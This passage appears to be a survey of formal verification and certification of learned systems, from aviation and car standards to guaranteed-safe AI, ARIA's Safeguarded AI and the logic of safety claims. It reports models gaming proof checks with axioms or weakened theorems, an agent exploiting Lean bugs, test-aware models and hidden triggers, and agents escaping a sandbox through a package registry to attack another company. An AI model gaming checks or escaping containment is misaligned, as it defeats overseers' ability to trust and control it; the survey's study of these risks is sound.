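Landgrebe says that the logical steps act as a filter that makes the system reliable, provided that the translation into logic is correct. Getting that translation right is most of the difficulty. If a learned model drops the word "not" from "I do not want to cancel", the prover will correctly derive that the customer wants to cancel. The ontology can also be wrong. Landgrebe's list treats "suspension" as a synonym for "revocation", so a customer who asked to suspend her contract while abroad could lose it.

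### Machine-checked causal inference

Errors in Mainzer's design can also come from the mathematics of causal inference, much of which proof assistants can now check. *Causal Smith* (Tan and Syrgkanis, 2026) describes a library of 8,179 causal inference definitions and theorems, all checked in Lean. The library includes the adjustment formula under the back-door criterion, the soundness of invariant causal prediction, and the conditions under which LiNGAM can identify the direction of causes. Language models wrote much of the library, while people chose the results, designed the structure and reviewed the formal statements.

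With such a library, a proof assistant could confirm that the 5.5% collision rate in the earlier braking-aid example follows from the causal graph and the assumed probabilities, but not that fog belongs in the graph. The proof would still be useful, because a formal theorem must list its assumptions, so an auditor can see exactly what the engineers assumed about the car.

Tan and Syrgkanis also built a system of language models that proposes new theorems about causal inference and tries to prove them. The outcomes of 144 runs were:

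| Outcome | Runs |
|---|---|
| Sound, new enough to publish and proved in Lean | 14 |
| Sound, but not new enough | 59 |
| Rejected at the proposal or for faulty mathematics | 71 |

All 14 successes filled a gap in a setting researchers had already studied, such as finding the best possible accuracy of a known kind of estimate. The system itself judged which results were new and important, without independent human ratings.

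Their runs also show how a checked proof can mislead. In one, a language model declared the difficult steps as axioms, so Lean accepted them without proof. In another, a model changed an assumption and proved a weaker theorem than its paper claimed. The system now scans for added axioms and has language models compare each formal statement with the intended one. Tan and Syrgkanis do not estimate how often this comparison is wrong.

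Most of the pieces of Mainzer's design therefore exist separately. Rizaldi and his colleagues can check a drive against formalised traffic law. Rizaldi's doctoral thesis, *Formal specification, monitoring, and verification of autonomous vehicles in Isabelle/HOL* (2019), covers the wider subject. Tan and Syrgkanis have machine-checked theorems about causal models, but these do not concern cars. Mainzer's slides give no implementation of the whole chain, and neither the traffic-rule checkers nor the causal library learns a causal model from a car's log and uses it to prove that the car obeys the law.

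## What certification rules ask of learned systems

A manufacturer that built Mainzer's whole chain would still need an authority to accept its proof as evidence. Aviation authorities already accept proofs about conventional software. For learned components, the rules for aircraft and cars and the EU's AI Act rely mainly on statistical tests and on records of how developers trained the network. They allow proofs but do not require them. None requires a causal model of the network, although safety engineers constantly use causal reasoning to work out how failures arise.

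### Aviation

According to *Autonomous Advanced Aerial Mobility* (2023), DO-178C is the main standard authorities use to approve software in commercial aircraft. It has five levels, from A, for software whose failure could cause a crash, to E, for software that does not affect safety. At the stricter levels, developers must trace the code to written requirements and test it against them. They must also measure how much of the code the tests execute, because code that no test executes may do something the requirements do not call for.

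DO-333, a supplement from 2011, lets developers replace some reviews and tests with formal analysis. The method must be sound, and developers must still run some tests on the real hardware. Airbus had already replaced some tests of small program units in the A380's software with proofs.

Neural networks fit these rules badly. In *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out that individual weights can't be traced to requirements. Measuring coverage is also pointless, because every input exercises all the neurons to some degree and one test can therefore give 100% coverage. DO-333 doesn't remove the difficulty, since a proof still needs a formal requirement.

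The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) responded with "learning assurance", which extends the checks to the data and the training. EASA's *Concept Paper*, now in its second issue, is provisional guidance that sets objectives for AI that assists people or works alongside them. In November 2025 EASA proposed detailed specifications in response to the AI Act, and planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply them to individual fields of aviation, according to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025).

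According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA wants developers to document their data, measure the network's performance on independent data and show that it withstands small disturbances. They must also give a numerical bound on how well the network generalises. This is hard because the simple bound discussed earlier is useless even for a network as small as those in ACAS Xu. EASA is still exploring formal methods as a way to meet such objectives, and has studied them with the manufacturer Collins Aerospace in *IPC Project ForMuLA*.

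EASA also wants engineers and pilots to be able to understand a network's outputs to an appropriate extent. Bezzecchi and colleagues mention heatmaps and extracted rules as techniques for this, and developers should add other safety measures where they cannot fully explain the network. Although a heatmap is not a causal model, this goes some way towards meeting Mainzer's demand for explanation.

EASA will not initially accept learned components at levels A and B, which cover the most dangerous functions. A joint European and American standard, ED-324/ARP6983, was due in mid-2026 and covers only levels C and D, because its drafters could not agree on guidance for the higher levels. Regulators thus accept Mainzer's premise that testing is not enough for such systems, but draw a more cautious conclusion from it.

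### An approval without a proof

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) prefers to learn from individual applications. Its best-documented case is a small Collins network that recommends a cruising altitude to pilots. In *Certifying the Future* (Evans, 2025), Kyle Ford of Collins says the company chose a modest function to test the certification path and worked on it with the FAA for over a year. The function is at level D, and the pilot decides whether to follow the advice.

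Collins submitted a description of the network and its operating conditions, an account of the data and training, and test results. The FAA then agreed on how this kind of evidence could satisfy its rules. Bezzecchi and colleagues mention no formal proof in the submission, and no other learned component that an authority approved based on one. Manufacturers rarely publish their certification files, so such an approval may exist.

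A proof would have been feasible for a network of this kind, because it replaces an existing algorithm, which can serve as the specification. In a session hosted by MathWorks, Collins presented a method for small networks that approximate a known function:

1. Divide the possible inputs into regions.
2. For each region, try to prove that the network's error stays below a limit everywhere in it.
3. Divide the regions more finely where necessary.

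Suppose the old algorithm recommends between 35,000 and 35,400 feet throughout a region, and a verifier proves that the network's answer lies between 34,800 and 35,600 feet. The two can differ by at most 600 feet. If the limit is 500, the engineer splits the region and tries again. The result covers every input without any assumption about how often each one occurs, so it is a much stronger generalisation bound than a statistical one. But with 100 slices per input, two inputs give 10,000 regions and six give a trillion, so the method cannot cover all possible camera images.

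Writers on certification often cite slowness as the reason for avoiding proofs. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) considers exact verification intractable beyond a few thousand neurons, and *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (2023) prefers a statistical verifier because it scales better. The 2026 verification competition suggests that the first judgement is too pessimistic, since the winning tool solved every problem set for the far larger VGG-16 network, though these covered only small changes to images. For most perception networks, the lack of a specification is now a better reason for avoiding proofs than slowness.

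The FAA may be more receptive to proofs than its first case suggests. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the agency worries that the joint standard focuses on the development process rather than the deployed network. It wants evidence of properties such as the network's expected error and its sensitivity to small changes in the input. A proof can directly establish a limit on that sensitivity, whereas even perfect training records can only show that a good result is more likely.

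### Road vehicles

ISO 26262, the main safety standard for electronics in cars, deals with malfunctions, such as a failed chip or a programming error. It has four levels, from A to D, with D the strictest. At every level, it highly recommends testing software units against their requirements. It gives formal verification the weaker grade of "recommended", and only at levels C and D.

A camera network that has not learned enough can miss a pedestrian without any malfunction. A second standard, ISO 21448, covers such performance limits. It requires developers to set a numerical acceptance criterion for each safety goal and targets for showing that the car meets it. A provisional specification from 2024, ISO/PAS 8800, adapts both standards to AI and calls for an assurance argument about the AI system.

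An **assurance case** sets out such an argument. It starts with a claim about the whole system, divides it into smaller claims, and attaches evidence to each one, with reasons why the evidence is sufficient. For a car that must not hit stationary obstacles, part of the case might look like this:

| Claim | Evidence | How the claim could still be false |
|---|---|---|
| A car that obeys the braking rule always stops in time if its brakes and sensors perform as assumed | Machine-checked proof | The equations leave out something important, such as a slope |
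| The brakes perform as assumed | Track tests | The tyres wear out |
| The monitor's code enforces the rule | Tests against a model, or a second proof | The tests miss a fault, or the proof covers a different version of the code |
| The cameras report obstacles in time | Tests on independently sampled scenes | The car meets new conditions |
| The backup sensor works when the cameras fail | Causal analysis of shared causes, followed by tests | Engineers overlook a cause |

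The proof makes one step in the argument certain, but the other steps still limit how safe the system can be shown to be. If the cameras and their backup fail together on one trip in 100,000 and the brakes fail on one in 10 million, the risk from these two causes is at most about one in 99,000 per trip, and a stronger proof would not reduce it.

An assurance case also depends on the attitude of the people who write it. In 2006 a British Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The official review by Charles Haddon-Cave found that the aircraft's safety case missed the danger, partly because the people involved assumed that an aircraft with thirty years of service was safe anyway. A table like the one above can also look complete when an important row is missing.

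### Burton's causal model

Causal analysis helps engineers find the missing rows. Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, starts from the condition that a safe system should ideally meet:

for every input i, A(i) ⇒ G(i, M(i))

Here A stands for the assumptions about the surroundings, M(i) is the system's output, and G is what the system guarantees. "Detect a pedestrian" is too vague to serve as G. Engineers have to decide what counts as a pedestrian, how far away and how hidden a pedestrian can be and still have to be detected, and how many misses in a row are acceptable.

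Burton does not think anyone can prove this condition for a realistic system. He instead requires the guarantee to hold, among inputs that satisfy A, with at least the probability set by the acceptance criterion. Engineers cannot calculate the actual probability, because nobody knows exactly how often each situation occurs on real roads. They have to infer it from other evidence, and Burton wants this "leap of faith" to be as small as possible.

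His causal model describes how a failure arises. Applied to an invented example, it has five steps:

1. The training pictures include few people in dark coats.
2. The network therefore recognises such people poorly.
3. A person in a dark coat steps into the road at dusk.
4. The network misses her.
5. No later check catches the mistake, and the car drives on.

Burton sorts the evidence by where engineers can break the chain. They can measure the overall failure rate, study particular weaknesses in the network, show how many errors the later checks catch, and improve the design or the data. Formal verification belongs to the study of weaknesses. In his sample analysis of a pedestrian detector, proofs appear in one of several rows, where they certify that small changes to the picture will not make the network miss someone. The proofs in this analysis do not address unrepresentative training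 data.

The causes matter because average detection rates can understate the risk. Suppose a camera network misses one pedestrian in 10,000, and a laser scanner detects 99% of pedestrians. If the failures are independent, the car misses one pedestrian in a million. But if all the camera's misses happen in fog, where the scanner detects only half the pedestrians, the car misses one in 20,000, fifty times as many. Burton therefore wants engineers to show how well the checks work for each class of error.

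This use of causal models differs from Mainzer's. Engineers draw the model from experience and then test parts of it, so they need no algorithm to discover it. The model describes how the network comes to fail, but not how it reaches each answer. Safety engineers have long analysed conventional machines in a similar way, so an auditor is likely to accept the approach. However, the model is only as complete as the engineers' knowledge. Burton also concedes that the field has reached no convincing consensus on whether learned systems can meet modern safety requirements, and he expects that any argument for them will need statistics on the remaining failures.

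### The AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, such as those that control critical infrastructure or serve as safety components in certain products, to manage risks, use suitable data, keep technical documents and logs, and allow for human oversight. The systems must also be appropriately accurate and robust, and providers must test them against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds". The articles on these duties mention neither formal proofs nor causal models, though a provider could offer either as supporting evidence.

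An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed these duties, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems the Act lists by use, such as recruitment systems, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety laws. For aircraft and cars, the Act requires the EU to take the duties into account when it writes further aviation and vehicle rules, rather than imposing the duties directly. This is why EASA has drafted its own specifications.

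The duties are too general for an auditor to check without further standards. *Safe and Certifiable AI Systems* (Schweighofer, Brune et al., 2025) stated that European bodies were still drafting these standards and that no detailed scheme for assessing compliance existed yet.

### Certifying by statistics

Schweighofer and colleagues describe the scheme that the Austrian inspection company TÜV Austria uses in the meantime. Its certificate is not an official assessment under the AI Act. The audit catalogue covers software security and ethics as well, but its central part has three requirements:

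- **A defined application domain.** The developer describes where the system will work, what inputs it accepts, and how to draw a random sample from that domain.
- **Minimum performance.** The developer sets thresholds that reflect the risks.
- **A statistical test.** The system must meet the thresholds on independent samples that played no part in its development.

The sampling method can change what a result means. In one example, a network looks for scratches on metal parts, 80% of them blue and 20% red. On a simple random sample, it could score 80% by getting every blue part right and every red part wrong. If the sample contains equal numbers of each colour, a score of 80% means the network gets at least 60% of the red parts right.

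The sample size matters too. Suppose the minimum accuracy is 90% and the network gets 94% right. With 100 samples, a network that was only 90% accurate would have an 11.7% chance of doing at least this well. That is above the usual 5% limit, so the network fails the test. With 200 samples the chance is 3.2%, and the network passes. A developer who kept submitting inadequate versions could eventually pass by luck. If each of 14 versions had a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passed would be 51%. The catalogue recommends stricter thresholds when there are many tests.

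Test data may also fail to be independent in ways that are hard to notice. Schweighofer and colleagues cite a network designed to detect pneumonia in X-rays, with a dataset of 112,120 images from 30,805 patients. Its developers first split the images at random, so the same patients appeared in both the training and validation data, and the network could recognise patients instead of the disease. It performed worse once they put each patient's images in only one of the two sets.

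The catalogue treats explanations as a tool that developers can use to find such faults, and warns against presenting them to users as a sign that an answer is trustworthy. Auditors certify performance in a defined domain, because there are too many possible inputs to check one by one and a learned model generalises from examples. They can therefore certify a scratch detector without waiting for a theory of neural networks, but this approach gives them no practical way to certify a system that is allowed to fail only once in a billion hours.

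SafeTRANS, a German research cluster for transport safety, sees the lack of theory as the fundamental barrier to certifying AI for safety-critical uses. Its *Roadmap on Foundations for Safety and Explainability of AI based Safety-Critical Applications* (2023), written with researchers and companies such as Bosch, Siemens and Volkswagen, calls for networks with guaranteed robustness and for ways to guarantee that learned systems respect known physical laws. According to the roadmap, current robustness proofs deal with input changes that have little to do with the needs of real applications.

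The roadmap began in 2021 as a submission to the German research ministry for a new research centre, so its authors had a reason to stress how much was missing. They also linked the car industry's retreat from highly autonomous driving to the lack of foundations. Waymo's robotaxi service has since shown that a company can deploy such cars before researchers have solved these problems.

The SafeTRANS roadmap identifies a weakness in purely statistical certification: before anyone can draw a representative sample, they have to know which features of the world matter. It gives the example of a diagnostic method that works only for white patients, with a database that does not record ethnicity. The method could score very well on a random sample from the hospital that built the database, and a hospital with different patients could not detect the problem from the data. SafeTRANS therefore asks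 whether causal models could define which features are relevant to a task. TÜV Austria's auditors ask for a written description of the domain, which they judge by how a reasonably informed user would understand it. A developer could use causal analysis to work out what that description has to include.

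## The same approach applied to general-purpose AI

The certification schemes for learned systems start from a defined task, such as finding scratches or recommending an altitude. A general-purpose AI system has no such task, since the same model may write code, answer medical questions and manage a company's purchasing. In 2024 a group of computer scientists proposed safety guarantees for such systems, using much the same components as Mainzer's approach. Nobody has yet demonstrated such a guarantee for a general-purpose system, and the British programme that set out to develop the idea has since turned to cybersecurity.

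### Guaranteed safe AI

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) agree with Mainzer that testing is not enough for safety-critical systems. They note that OpenAI spent months evaluating ChatGPT, yet users got round its safety precautions within a day of its release. The problem is worse with more capable systems, because a model might recognise that it is being tested and behave well only during the test, or contain a hidden trigger that is cryptographically hard to detect. Powerful AI will also change the conditions in which it works, so developers should assume that a distribution shift will occur.

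They overstate what testing shows when they write that a car that drives a million miles without help from its test driver probably has a failure rate below one per million miles. A car with exactly that rate has a 37% chance of driving a million miles without a failure. By the rule of three, the test shows with 95% confidence only that the rate is below three per million miles.

They want developers to provide a guarantee with three components, each of which has a counterpart in Mainzer's design for a car:

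| Component | Mainzer's counterpart | What is new |
|---|---|---|
| World model, which describes how the AI system affects its surroundings | Causal model learned from the car's log | It must include every future effect that matters to the specification, and allow for doubt about the model itself |
| Safety specification, which defines acceptable effects | Traffic rules written as formulas | It may limit the probability of harm, and the public should ideally help to set the limit |
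| Verifier, which issues a certificate that others can check | Proof assistant | It may prove a limit on a probability instead of ruling out every failure |

An invented example shows how such a certificate works. An AI system manages a hospital's backup battery, which starts with 10 units of charge. In the world model, the battery gains a unit each hour with probability 2/3 and loses one with probability 1/3. The specification allows at most a 1% chance that the battery ever runs empty.

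The certificate is the function V(n) = 1/2ⁿ, where n is the current charge. Anyone can check two facts about it:

- When the battery is empty, V is 1.
- At any other charge, the average of V an hour later is ⅔ × V/2 + ⅓ × 2V, which equals V.

The average of V therefore never rises above its starting value of 1/2¹⁰, or 1/1,024. If the chance of the battery ever running empty were greater than that, the average would eventually exceed this value. So the chance is at most about 0.1%, however long the system runs. Finding a suitable function can be very hard, but checking this one takes a line of arithmetic.

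Suppose the engineers aren't sure of the probabilities, and the chance of gaining a unit might be only 3/5. The same method, with V(n) = (2/3)ⁿ, then gives a 1.7% chance of running empty. If the engineers can justify a 90% weight on the original model and 10% on the pessimistic one, the overall chance is about 0.26%, and the system passes. If they have no basis for weights, they have to use the worst case, and the system fails. Dalrymple and colleagues want guarantees to handle both kinds of uncertainty, which they call Bayesian and Knightian respectively.

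Neither calculation protects against an error that all the models share. These models assume the battery can store any amount of charge. A real battery that holds at most 10 units would certainly run empty eventually, after about eight months on average if it started full. The certificate would still be a correct proof about the modelled battery, but it wouldn't apply to the real one. This is the same kind of failure as the wet road, but a model of a general-purpose system's surroundings can leave out far more.

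### The British programme

In 2024, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) launched a programme to develop the idea, with David Dalrymple as director. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* puts the programme's budget at £59 million. The plan centred on a "gatekeeper", which ARIA (2025) described as combining a formal world model and safety specifications for one field of application with learned components that propose actions and generate verifiable guarantees. ARIA hoped for guarantees like those people expect from nuclear power and passenger aviation.

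ARIA named supply chains, clinical trials and the balancing of electricity grids as possible demonstrations. One team interviewed more than 80 people in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of the processes. The demonstrations also had a political purpose. Ammann writes in *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised thesis of May 2026, that they were meant to build a consensus that developers should deploy powerful AI only through gatekeepers.

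In November 2025, before it could test that plan, the programme cancelled its machine-learning part, for which it had set aside £18 million. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that general AI models had improved faster than he expected and would probably soon have the necessary skills anyway. He also thought ARIA would more likely than not have rejected every applicant.

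ARIA then dropped the next round of funding for physical applications such as grids. It had wanted to show a safer way to deploy powerful AI than giving everyone access to a chatbot. But ARIA wrote that the rapid progress had falsified the hypothesis that "high-risk dual-use AI might not be made openly available". By early 2026 Dalrymple doubted that the science of making AI reliable would be ready in time, given the economic pressure. Mint's *‘We will be outcompeted’*, which relays his interview with the *Guardian*, reports that he saw controlling and limiting the damage as the next best option.

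Dalrymple has since become an adviser to the programme, and Nora Ammann has replaced him as director. She writes in her thesis that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme now builds open-source tools that AI agents can use to write formal models, specifications and proofs, and is applying them to cybersecurity first. Physical systems remain a later goal, but the programme is due to end in late 2027. ARIA's *Funded projects* showed in September 2026 that cybersecurity teams could still apply for funding, while some theoretical projects had closed and others continued.

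The programme's emphasis has moved from guaranteeing what an AI system does to protecting other systems from it. ARIA gave the pace of AI development as its reason, not a technical obstacle, so the change does not show that a gatekeeper would fail. But it is evidence against the hope that companies would hold back powerful systems until somebody had built a gatekeeper.

### Proof as the only path

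Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, who also co-wrote the 2024 proposal, made a stronger claim in *Provably safe systems* (2023). They argued that proof is the only path to controllable artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's. They reasoned that even the most intelligent system cannot prove a false statement. People could therefore ask an untrusted AI system to design a program or a chip, demand a proof that the design meets their requirements, and check the proof with a small trusted program. They would not need to understand the AI system or know its goals.

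This is a good argument about mathematics, but a checker is a program and can have bugs. *Safety Is Π1, Provability Is Σ1* (Kang and Kim, 2026) reports that a recent version of Lean fixed three faults that AI systems had found in its checking. An OpenAI agent had used one of the faults to produce two separate proofs of a false statement. OpenAI reported the faults, so the search made Lean safer in this case, but it also showed that a capable AI system can get a false statement past a real checker.

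Proof is the "only" path to control if control requires certainty about every future case. But people control aircraft and power stations without proofs about the whole machine, by combining tests, backups, inspections and rules for operators. Tegmark and Omohundro would have to show that these methods cannot make the risk from a very capable system small enough. That claim is plausible for a system that looks for weaknesses in its controls, but it doesn't follow from the fact that nobody can prove a falsehood.

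### Dickson's objections

Andrew Dickson raised a different difficulty in 2024: such a proof would need things that nobody has.

**An adequate model of the world** is the most obvious of these. Physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of symbolic rules from which a prover could predict the consequences of an AI system's actions. To prove that a DNA-synthesis machine will never make anything dangerous, for example, engineers would need a model that predicts what any sequence could do in a human body.

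**A formal definition of harm** is also missing. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that neither harm nor causation is easy to formalise in general, though they cite theoretical proposals for both. The choice of definition affects whether a system can be shown to comply. The braking aid discussed earlier halves the collision rate, so it passes a rule that compares overall rates. A stricter rule might forbid any collision that would not have happened without the aid, and even a perfect randomised trial could not show whether the aid complies.

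Dickson's remaining objection is that a proof covers the formulas, not the physical machine. As with the braking rule, only inspection and measurement can show whether the formulas match a particular machine, and someone may tamper with the machine afterwards.

Omohundro replied that the known laws of physics cover everything in ordinary human experience, and that each branch of engineering has formal models and design rules, which researchers have begun to translate into Lean. He added that engineers can design new systems to be verifiable, so nobody needs to verify arbitrary ones. He was not worried about how much effort proofs had taken in the past, because experts expected AI systems to prove theorems as well as people with doctorates by 2026.

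That forecast now looks accurate. Kang and Kim report that in October 2026 OpenAI released more than 700 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. Many have formal versions in Lean, but OpenAI warned that some of the results without them could have problems. The point about design is also right, and seL4 and CompCert are examples.

The reply about physics only partly answers Dickson. Knowing the fundamental laws does not give a prover a usable model, because nobody can calculate from the laws of particle physics what a new protein will do in a cell. Engineers rely on approximations they have tested within certain limits. These are good enough for proofs about chips and bridges, but biology has few that are as reliable.

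Omohundro says he is mainly concerned with making infrastructure safe against attacks by AI. This goal allows much narrower specifications, such as a requirement that a device never leak its cryptographic keys. That requirement can be written without defining harm, but it does not guarantee that the AI system does no harm.

A narrow rule also protects only the systems its writers had in mind. Suppose an AI-written program sends valid requests to another company's database, and an unknown bug there makes the database delete its records. To rule this out, a proof would need a model of every machine the program might contact, including those machines' undiscovered bugs.

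The objection about symbols still applies, because even with a good proof about a chip's design, someone has to check that the factory built the chip as designed. Omohundro also acknowledged that an AI system hiding outside the verified infrastructure could be a huge problem. His long-term plan requires all AI systems to run on a single proved infrastructure. Governments and companies would have to agree to that, which no mathematical proof can guarantee.

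### What kind of claim "never does harm" is

Kang and Kim's paper, a preprint from November 2026, gives a logical reason for wanting proofs. Let Viol(P, x, s) mean that program P, running on input x for s steps, has broken a given rule. Anyone can settle a single case of this by running the program. The claim that P is safe covers every case:

Safe(P) = for all x and all s, not Viol(P, x, s)

Logicians call this a Π₁ statement. One violation refutes it, but passing a finite list of tests confirms it only if the tester knows that the list is complete. The opposite claim, that some input breaks the rule, is a Σ₁ statement, which a single example proves. A defender has to cover every input because an attacker needs to find only one that breaks the rule.

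Using AI to choose the tests does not remove this difference. A tester could take any program, try as many inputs as its budget allows and report "no violation found" if none of them breaks the rule. Kang and Kim prove, under mild conditions, that such a tester will give this report for infinitely many unsafe programs, however it chooses the inputs. If it were wrong about only finitely many, adding a list of those exceptions would produce a tester that correctly sorts all programs into safe and unsafe. Alan Turing's 1936 work on what machines can compute implies that no program can do this.

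A proof about one particular program is still possible, for instance with an invariant like the one for the braking car.

Kang and Kim apply this to an incident in July 2026. OpenAI was running AI agents on hacking tasks in a sandbox, an isolated environment that it had tested and validated. The agents escaped through the package registry, the one component with limited internet access, and about 700 of them attacked the AI company Hugging Face. No list of passed tests could have established that escape was impossible. But Kang and Kim add that a proof might not have prevented the escape either. The people who validated the sandbox thought of the registry as a way to fetch software packages, but the agents could also use it to send requests to other servers. A proof based on the same understanding of the registry would have been valid but would not have prevented the escape.

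Kang and Kim conclude that engineers should build any system containing an AI agent so that it can be proved safe before deployment. Their argument supports a weaker conclusion, that certainty about every case requires a proof. They define assurance as all or nothing, so a system without a proof has none. By that definition, Waymo's 271 million miles provide no assurance about the next trip, but they are strong evidence of a low rate of injury crashes, which is what a passenger wants to know.

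Turing's result is also about methods that must work for every program, so it gives no reason to think that any particular AI system is impossible to verify. Strictly speaking, it does not apply to real computers, which have finite memory. Kang and Kim concede this, but answer that a machine with n bits has up to 2ⁿ states, far too many to check. That is true of a server, but 40 tests covered every possible behaviour of the timing module in Mainzer's network switch.

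For general-purpose AI, the bigger problem is that many safety claims do not have this logical form. Suppose the claim is that an AI system always shuts down eventually after being ordered to. No finite observation can refute this, because a system that is still running might shut down in the next minute. Adding a ten-second deadline makes it a Π₁ statement. A limit of one in a million on the probability of harm has yet another form, since one harmful case doesn't refute it. Nobody can write the program that computes Viol for harm in the everyday sense. For example, a record of everything an AI system told a patient is not enough to determine whether the advice harmed her.

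### Uses within reach

Proofs are most practical where the rule is about data inside a computer. Dalrymple's leading candidate for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall for power grids, water systems and air traffic control. These systems now use the internet for connections that once had their own wires. A firewall's specification can define exactly which messages may pass, and a proof can cover every message.

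There is some evidence that this works against real attackers. Ammann cites a programme by DARPA, the American defence research agency, in which verified components such as seL4 withstood sustained attacks by expert testers on real systems, including a helicopter. In *DARPA convenes colloquium to advance rigorous cybersecurity techniques* (Daigle, 2025), Kathleen Fisher, then an office director at DARPA, calls the technology "ready for widespread adoption". Fisher led the helicopter programme and now runs ARIA, so she is well informed but not neutral. Her assessment also concerns conventional software, for which people can write a specification.

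Checking an AI system's outputs is also realistic when the requirements are exact. If the system proposes a schedule for power stations, a small program that has been proved correct can confirm that supply meets the forecast demand in every hour and that no line carries more than its limit. This check works however the AI system found the schedule. The guarantee depends on the accuracy of the forecast and the line limits, but engineers already know how to estimate both and add a margin.

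Other researchers want to build the reasoning into the AI system itself. In early 2026, DARPA started a programme called CLARA to combine machine learning closely with automated reasoning (Daigle, 2026, *AI assurance the aim of new DARPA program*). CLARA resembles Mainzer's proposal more than ARIA's current work does. DARPA was still inviting proposals when CLARA launched, so there is no evidence yet from the programme that the combination works.

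Open-ended behaviour is much harder to verify because most of its effects depend on how people respond. If an AI agent handles a company's email, a verified mail server could guarantee that the agent writes only to approved addresses and never attaches a file from the payroll folder. But the agent could still persuade a manager to send the file herself. To guarantee that it won't, engineers would need a formal definition of manipulation and a model of how the manager might react to any message.

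Dalrymple and colleagues recommend that a world model err on the side of caution where possible, by allowing for more outcomes than can really occur. But if the model allowed for every possible reaction by the manager to any message, every message would be rejected. If the engineers exclude some reactions to make the agent useful, the guarantee holds only as long as the manager never reacts in those ways.
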